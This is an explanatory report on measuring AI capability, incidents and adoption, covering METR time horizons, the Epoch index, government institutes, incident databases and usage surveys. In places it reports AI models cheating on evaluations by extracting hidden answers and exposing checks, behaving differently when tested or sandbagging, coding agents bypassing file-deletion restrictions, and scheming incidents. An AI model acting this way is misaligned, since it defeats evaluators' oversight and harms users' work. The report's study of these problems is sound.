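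METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) drops that assumption and re-analyzes the results of 26 models on 228 tasks by fitting a flexible curve. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in this range are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the curve is close to METR's straight line, so the finding casts more doubt on the speed of earlier progress than on the rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

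Cheating did more damage to the series than any of these statistical questions. In June 2026 METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it wrote its intermediate submissions so that they exposed the hidden checks on its work. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs, as figures in R&D World show:

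| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The interval around the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours (less than two working days to more than five working years). It is so wide because excluding the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The usual rule may also mislead, by understating the ability of a model that cheated but might have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

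*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of tests that METR published on 20 November 2026. The set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on programming. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

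These tasks resemble research work more closely than the old ones do, but the results are somewhat less accurate. METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, and human graders may disagree about whether a test design is useful, which cannot happen with an automatic check.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the need for very long tasks by combining existing benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI). Most benchmarks stop being informative within one to three years because the best models come close to full marks. The index links old and new benchmarks through the models that have taken both.

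The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Put simply, it assumes:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The calculation estimates all these values together, so a model ranks higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. GPT-5 mini, for instance, has an index value of about 142 at its medium setting. In Epoch AI's published data, it scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but 19% on the harder FrontierMath.

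The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rise from 130 to 143 does not mean that a model is 10% better. METR's hours are easier to understand, but the index includes more models, covers subjects such as mathematics that METR's main test leaves out, and can compare models that never took the same test. In a summer 2026 version of its results page, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon and warned readers against treating the series as a complete record.

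A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 across subjects. These correlations support using a common scale, but a model can still be much weaker in one field than its overall score suggests.

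The index helps track how fast AI is progressing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, shows how the method can detect a sudden acceleration, such as one that might occur if AI systems took over AI research. Epoch estimates that frontier models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The periods differ, so the gap may reflect a recent acceleration, a difference in method, or both.

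### Testing by public institutes

METR and Epoch mostly measure general ability. Governments want to know more specifically whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Some tests for this require secret information, or specialists whom a small non-profit cannot easily hire.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its own *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It first published an account of the trends in December 2025. The tests cover cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

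The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models succeeded at apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the cybersecurity tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Safeguards also improved. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get round one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* notes that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

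Outsiders would struggle to produce a finding like the increase from minutes to hours, because the work requires experts in biology, experts in attacking models, and cooperation from the developer. However, the comparison covers only two models, and protection varied between companies.

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access voluntarily, sometimes before release, and could stop doing so. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works on a similar basis. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving it access to their major new models before and after release.

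Evaluators can test open-weight models without such an agreement. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. CAISI is independent of the companies, but its parent department also promotes American technology, so a comparison between American and Chinese models deserves checking by someone with no stake in either country's models.

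Concordia AI, a non-governmental AI safety organisation in Beijing, launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform assesses Chinese, American and European models for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of human control. It scores each model on dangerous capability and on safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. A very capable model that refuses harmful requests can therefore rank as less risky than a weaker one that complies. The platform puts Chinese and foreign models through the same tests, which is valuable because American and British institutes have closer ties with American developers. But it relies largely on published benchmarks and lacks the access that developers sometimes give to the British institute.

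The British and American institutes also compare methods through an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, but shared methods help less when a developer does not provide the model.

### What testers do not get to see

A test result describes one version of a model at one time. Developers can test early versions during training, but outsiders usually receive a version that is finished or nearly finished. METR's process then takes at least one or two weeks. By the time the result is public, the developer may already be training or using a better one.

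METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, gave a rare look at this gap. METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including scores of unreleased models, and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The data included three models that had finished training between July and October and were unavailable outside the company.

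Anthropic's own document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR explained that its figure of 1.9 was higher because it counted the unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The intervals are wide enough that there may be no real difference between 1.7 and 1.9, but a monitor limited to released models cannot check whether there is one.

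As a condition of this access, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the cuts leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

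OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, including a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR had accepted the same conditions for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR therefore depended on OpenAI for both the model and permission to publish, though this does not imply that OpenAI changed the findings. If testers had a legal right to access models and publish their findings, they would not need the company's permission for either.

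AI models can also perform very differently in daily work than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This suggests a horizon of only a few hours, although METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for another company's model. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research.

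The comparison is not quite fair, since OpenAI's staff chose the agents' tasks and may have given them harder ones as the models improved. But it is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse when a task is messy and when people judge the whole result. Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Even a perfect test before release would not show how many customers use a model for fraud, or how often the model fails its users.

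A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2026 review that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model might refuse dangerous requests in what looks like a test and accept them elsewhere, or it might do badly on purpose to hide an ability. Some test runs in 2026 also reached real computer systems, so the effects of a test are not always confined to the test. Testers who can read a model's chain of thought may find passages where it mentions being tested. But a model can also react to signs of a test without mentioning them, and its transcript then looks the same as one from a model that did not detect the test.

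## Incident databases built from news and public reports

Incident databases collect cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm in real use, and most of them draw these cases from the news. Stanford's AI Index takes its incident figures from two of them, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Both are meant to cover the whole world, but the OECD's recent monthly count is about eleven times that of the AI Incident Database.

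### How editors build the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and depends on people to find and sort its cases. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article. An editor checks that an AI system played a large enough part in the case, then adds the article to an existing incident or opens a new one. Cases in which AI nearly caused harm also qualify. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 2,724 articles attached to 529 of these incidents, or about five per incident, for their study of news coverage, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*.

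Deciding whether events count as one incident or several takes judgement. In February 2026, an AI coding agent reportedly published a blog post making accusations against a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute, then retracted its article because it presented apparently AI-generated text as quotations from the maintainer. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), one of the database's regular updates, lists these as two incidents. That is reasonable because two systems may have failed in different ways, but another editor could have filed them as one.

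The database also labels the technical causes of incidents, which researchers have to infer from public information. In one example from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, and the database lists the cause as "distributional bias", roughly meaning unrepresentative training data. The paper points out that neither this database nor the OECD's contains activity logs, details of the system or information about the tools it used. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, an investigator would need these records to find out why.

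### How the OECD sorts the news automatically

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software where the AI Incident Database uses editors. It applies definitions that the OECD published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
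- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news story becomes an entry:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. The OECD takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
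2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, industry and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
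5. The software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones on file, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD's monitor runs every day on events that are one to four days old, so it is much faster than a database that relies on editors. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles. In November 2024 it switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and it is still relabelling earlier entries. Until it finishes, any trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change in method.

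The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines hazards broadly. In late November 2026 it held about 19,438 incidents and hazards. Of the 17 entries at the top of the list, ten were hazards, including a warning by the Pope about military AI and a JP Morgan forecast of job losses. The label "incident" can be broad too. One of the other seven entries was a restructuring at the software company SAP, which counted as an incident because of layoffs that, according to the entry's summary, the company was only considering.

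### A reporting form that is not yet open

News articles often leave out basic facts, such as which version of a product failed, so the OECD has designed a standard form for people who know about an incident first-hand. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible items from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four systems and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

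Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The optional items include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, the organisation behind it, the number of people affected, the steps needed to reproduce the failure, and any action the developer has taken. A short mandatory list makes reporting easier for a member of the public who may not know the other details. However, a report could meet every requirement without identifying the product, and a regulator could do little with it.

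The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit reports to its monitor. In early December 2026, almost two years after publishing the form, it still described the submission process as "being developed", so nobody yet reports to the monitor this way. For now, the monitor's software uses some of the form's categories to label news stories. The OECD has also encouraged national authorities to try the form, which they could do without waiting for the monitor.

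### Why the two counts differ

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the most commonly compared figures. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, while the OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone.

The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months, about 11 times the other database's rate of about 30 a month (362 over twelve months). This comparison is fairer than one based on January, the monitor's highest month, when its count of 435 was more than 14 times the other database's monthly rate.

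| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average per month | 30 (2025) | 326 (six months to January 2026) |
| Who selects cases | Human editors | Language models |
| Languages | Mostly English | Many |
| Events without harm | Near misses count as incidents | Hazards have a separate label |
| Usual delay | Days to years | One to four days |

Much of the gap probably arises because software can go through a thousand AI stories a day in many languages, which a few editors can't do, and because submissions lean towards cases that were prominent in the English-language press. The OECD also defines incidents broadly, including indirect harm and harm to "communities". In November 2026 the monitor recorded as an incident an AI-generated Dostoevsky who comments on politics for the Russian channel RT, on the ground that propaganda harms communities.

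The two databases also count in different units, and neither unit is consistent. The OECD warns that if newspapers return to a story after more than four days, the monitor is likely to treat the new articles as a separate event, which raises the count. Other entries lower the count by combining many events. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry for a whole year's growth in deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices and videos. Another entry covers over 1,000 data breaches in South Korea. Its machine-written summary dates them to the first ten months of 2023, but the entry is from November 2026, so either the story was old or the software got the year wrong.

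Hazards do not seem to explain the difference. Stanford HAI links to a version of the monitor filtered to show only incidents, so the 435 appears to exclude hazards. The monitor's full total of over 19,000 includes them, which matters when someone quotes it as the number of times AI has caused harm. Measuring how much each of the other causes contributes would require matching the two databases entry by entry.

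Both databases show a steep rise. The increase from 233 to 362 is 55%, close to the 50% a year that TIME reporter Booth (2026) gives for the AI Incident Database between 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI notes that the two sources agree on the direction despite their different methods. However, both depend on journalists, so a surge of press interest in AI would raise both counts, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that incidents are increasing.

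### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD partly corrects for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. At a conference in Singapore, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while this share stayed stable. In November 2026, it wrote on the monitor's website that incidents had "gone down as a share of all AI news".

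The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some themes gained share over time, some lost it, and others received attention in bursts.

A theme's share of entries can fall while its number of cases rises. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 entries one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share halves but its cases increase by half. An official who set priorities by share would move staff away from privacy just as the problem was growing. The study is better read as a record of which AI harms interested the press, and when.

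The stable overall share is also weak evidence about safety. Incidents make up about 1% of AI events, or ten in every 1,000. If a boom in AI investment produced enough business stories to double the number of AI events, with no extra incidents, the share would fall to about 0.5% even though AI was causing as much harm as before. The stable share does show that the rising incident count doesn't prove AI is becoming more dangerous, because coverage of AI in general has grown about as fast.

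### What the press covers and what editors find later

News coverage of AI risks also varies by country and political leaning. Allaham and colleagues analysed 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to identify the negative effects in each article and sort them by type of risk. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them much less space than those in the other four countries. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental risks.

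A database built from different newspapers would therefore probably show a different mix of harms, even if the same events had happened. The study is indirect evidence for this because it covers articles about possible risks as well as actual events. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. All the articles were in English, and the differences between countries might be larger in a sample that included local languages.

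Atherton reports that the editors of the AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, many of which had happened earlier. Of the first 26 on the list, only eight took place in those three months and ten took place before 2026. Eight of those ten date from 2025, so the count for that year has probably risen since Stanford HAI published it as 362. The newest year is also hard to compare with older ones because editors have had less time to find its incidents.

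Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe for cases that the database had missed. He found fake videos of local doctors and journalists advertising medical products in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and a Croatian case from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić. Maps of the database from before and after this search would appear to show an outbreak of AI fraud in the region, even though the only change was where an editor had looked.

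Incident databases would miss some harms even if their editors could read every newspaper. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third public collection, AIAAIC. It warns that news and legal reports favour sudden, alarming events. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is seldom a single event for a journalist to report. In all 1,331 cases, the account came from someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit, rather than directly from the child.

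### Finding incidents without the press

Users of AI often post about failures that no newspaper would print. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts to look for "scheming", which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, in four stages:

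1. They searched for posts that combined terms for AI with terms related to scheming, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared conversation.
2. A preliminary screening removed posts that did not report an incident.
3. They scored the remaining reports out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and kept those with five or more.
4. They merged reports of the same incident.

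This process identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. Monthly incidents increased 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7-fold. Growing interest therefore seems to explain only part of the rise. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but in some, coding agents bypassed restrictions on deleting files and users lost important work.

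The figure of 698 includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction without hiding the fact, so it is not a count of deceptive AI systems. Dividing it by the number of transcripts does not show how common such behaviour is, because the search terms selected posts that were likely to describe it. Screenshots can be faked, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that conversations behind share links cannot. Their comparison with the number of posts does not account for the use of AI agents, which may have grown quickly over the same six months.

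Even so, the method picks up cases that the news-based databases would mostly miss, and it needs no cooperation from AI companies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that public posts could reveal an incident within minutes, while a database may take weeks or months to add it. The method misses anything that users don't see or don't share, which includes most of what happens inside companies.

In April 2025 the American non-profit MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially report tampering with models, voice cloning and other attacks on AI systems, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A company may tell MITRE about an attack it would never announce. But the reports are voluntary and confidential, so the public cannot use them to count attacks.

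### The missing denominator

Road safety officials can divide the number of crashes by the distance people drive. For most AI systems nobody outside the company has the equivalent of the distance. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

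recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that someone records

A regulator mainly wants to know the middle term, how dangerous the systems are, but the databases give only the product of the terms. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from someone who knows the data well.

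The rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 supports few conclusions without the other terms. The growth rates below are invented for illustration.

| If use grew by | and the share recorded grew by | then harm per use changed by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | +29% |
| 20% | 30% | about 0% |
| 100% | 0% | −22% |

All three rows fit the same 362 incidents, so the trend in the AI Incident Database is compatible with AI becoming more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

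Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, found that OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This may be because OpenAI's products are worse, because more people use them, or because journalists are quicker to write about a famous company. According to the paper, incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

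Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating harm and use separately for a narrow question, which has to state who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. If harm grows faster than use, harm per use is rising. The method relies on changes over time because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. Comparing changes helps less if press attention is also changing. When the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

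They tried the method on conversations in which Americans sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. It had 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three were safety tests. The other three combined many cases, and one of these entries was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, and the number of conversations they represented rose at least 5,000-fold. Much of the second increase probably reflects what organisations chose to publish in 2025, since similar conversations in 2024 would have gone unrecorded unless someone reported them.

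*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) made a broader attempt to compare incidents with use across the whole field, as an insurer would need to. It combined the AI Incident Database with lawsuits, OpenAI and Anthropic figures on banned accounts, and American reports of child abuse material, and found that incidents had declined relative to use. Some of its choices inflate the number of incidents, which makes the finding more cautious. But the data on banned accounts are missing for 2023 and partly estimated for 2024. The paper also suggests that the press increasingly ignores individual failures as AI becomes routine, which would make incidents appear to fall relative to use even if AI were just as harmful as before.

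## Surveys of AI use and the companies' own usage data

Estimating harm per use requires knowing how much people use AI. Statistical agencies, central banks and consultancies survey firms and individuals to find out. AI companies can measure use directly because their systems record what customers do.

### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from under a fifth to almost nine in ten. The US Census Bureau surveys American firms every two weeks, and about 18% of them reported using AI at the end of 2025. The McKinsey survey cited in Stanford's AI Index puts the figure at 88% of organisations. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's result with those of two other American surveys from November 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals about their own use, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's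 survey asks senior executives about their firms.

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms of all sizes | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | People in organisations worldwide | Organisations that use AI | 88% |

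These results can all be accurate because they measure different things. Suppose an economy has ten firms. One has 1,000 employees and uses AI, and the other nine have ten employees each and do not. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 92% of employees work for one that does. If 200 people at the large firm use AI themselves, 18% of all employees use it.

The American economy is similarly lopsided. The table below combines Allen's figures on firm size with Census Bureau rates of AI use up to early October 2026. The software developer Simon Willison averaged these rates over six successive surveys (Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate for the smallest firms is a simple average of the rates for four size groups.

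| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Counting every firm equally gives an overall rate of 23%. Weighting firms by their share of jobs gives 34% from the same answers.

Allen thought the surveys probably disagreed mainly because they sampled differently and used different units of analysis. Later evidence makes this doubtful for the two American business surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, found that weighting by employment raised the bureau's rate from 18% to 32%, still less than half of the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The Atlanta Fed's sample also contains many more large firms, but applying the Census Bureau's rates in the table to that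 sample's mix of firm sizes gives only about 30%, whereas 69% of the firms in the sample said they used AI.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what counts as use and who answers. The Atlanta Fed's list of seven AI technologies includes robotics and machine learning for data processing. When Allen looks only at large language models, the share of workers whose firm uses them falls to 54%. Allen also suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use, while about a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they do not know. Only about 20,000 of the 200,000 firms in each Census round reply, so even the official figure could be wrong if firms that use AI are more or less willing to answer than other firms.

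Some surveys sample only an unusual group. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August 2026, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census Bureau's rate for small firms was about a quarter of that. Owners who seek out an investment bank's business course are probably keener than most to try new tools. McKinsey's 88% has a similar limitation, because its sample is not designed to represent all of a country's firms, most of which are tiny.

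Adoption rates also depend on the period a survey asks about, and a high rate can go with very light use. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

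### What happens when the question changes

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", which would include the advertisements.

The rate rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% under the new wording, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. Under the old wording, it had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. Two months of growth at that pace would explain less than one point of the 7.3-point jump, and the new wording probably explains most of the rest.

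The change also affected some industries much more than others. Allen reports that the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but by 47% in professional services. This is probably because a factory can use AI in its accounts department without using it to make anything, whereas a consultancy that uses AI to write reports is already using it to produce its service. Someone who joined the old and new figures in one chart would wrongly conclude that AI use among manufacturers had suddenly jumped.

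The trend is clearer on the new question. The rate was about 18% at the turn of the year and 19.8% in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October it was 24.6%. Firms have become better at predicting their own use. TechInformed reports that in late 2023 they expected adoption to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

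The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and adds that the earlier name was AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the results on either side of the change:

| Answer | Last survey with the old name | First survey with the new name |
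|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The new name is the most likely explanation for the rise in "do not know", though nobody has shown that it was the cause. Successive surveys go to different groups of firms, but with about 20,000 replies, a jump of more than four points is much larger than chance would normally produce. The rise also makes the trend in AI use ambiguous, because use fell slightly as a share of all firms but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among firms that answered yes or no.

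The European Union's official survey of businesses asks about eight specific AI technologies, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* argues that the American question may miss a substantial share of the AI use that the European survey would count. A manager may not think of invoice-reading software as AI unless a list mentions that kind of tool. Two longer Census questionnaires, one covering more technologies and the other more business functions, found higher rates. A difference between the official American and European figures is weak evidence that businesses in one economy use AI more than those in the other.

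Official statistics can also be slow. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes its business figures every two weeks, but it collected data on household AI use in June 2025 and released them in April 2026 (*New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026).

### Letting a model read the conversations

Surveys rely on people to know and report their own AI use. An AI company can examine its customers' conversations directly, but having staff read them would invade privacy, so Anthropic and OpenAI use software to sort them.

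Anthropic's Economic Index covers Claude.ai, a chat service used mostly by consumers, and the company's own API, through which other software, mostly built by businesses, sends requests to Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. The questions covered the purpose (work, education or personal), how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had, and whether it succeeded. The company published the combined results.

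Claude can sort far more conversations than people could read, but it is judging its own success, and only from the transcript. If a user thanks Claude for code that fails the next day, the transcript still looks like a success. It can also be unclear whether a request is for work, since an employee and a student may ask for help with the same spreadsheet.

In the January edition, Anthropic reported more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the sampled conversations, and most of the heavily used tasks related to coding. Just over half of the conversations were "augmentation", in which the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback. API traffic was mostly automation, in which Claude carries out a task with little human involvement. Data from the chat service alone would therefore understate how much AI is working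 without people.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples conversations more often, which shows how use varies by the hour, and adds a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. It also reports early results from a survey the company began in April. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage data for their occupations suggested, and over 35% expected it could do most of their work within a year. The difference between the survey and the usage data could mean that the data miss some uses, or that people overestimate what AI can do for them.

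OpenAI has published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers on a representative sample of conversations. The analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The researchers estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. An economist's blog post, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), describes the study as relying on privileged access to the company's data.

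The ChatGPT and Claude results describe different customers, so they do not contradict each other. A government that had only Anthropic's data would think of AI largely as a programming tool, while one that had only OpenAI's would think of it as a general adviser that people mostly use outside work.

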